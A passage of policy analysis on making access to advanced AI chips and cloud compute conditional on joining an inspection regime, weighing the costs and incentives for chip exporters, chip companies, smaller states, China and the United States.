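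Tying market access to membership is the strongest inducement in the record, but it also requires the largest concessions from the countries offering it. Chipmaking countries would sell advanced chips, and cloud companies would rent them out, only to customers that accepted inspection. Chip companies would lose some sales, but Baker and colleagues think they might gain others, because verifying how customers use chips reduces the need for blanket bans on their countries. Smaller states would have little choice but to join, and many would resent it, particularly if the exporters escaped inspection themselves. China's membership matters most, and it would join only if that brought it chips it cannot get now. The United States would have to give up part of the lead that its export controls protect, and the longer it waits, the less China will need American chips.
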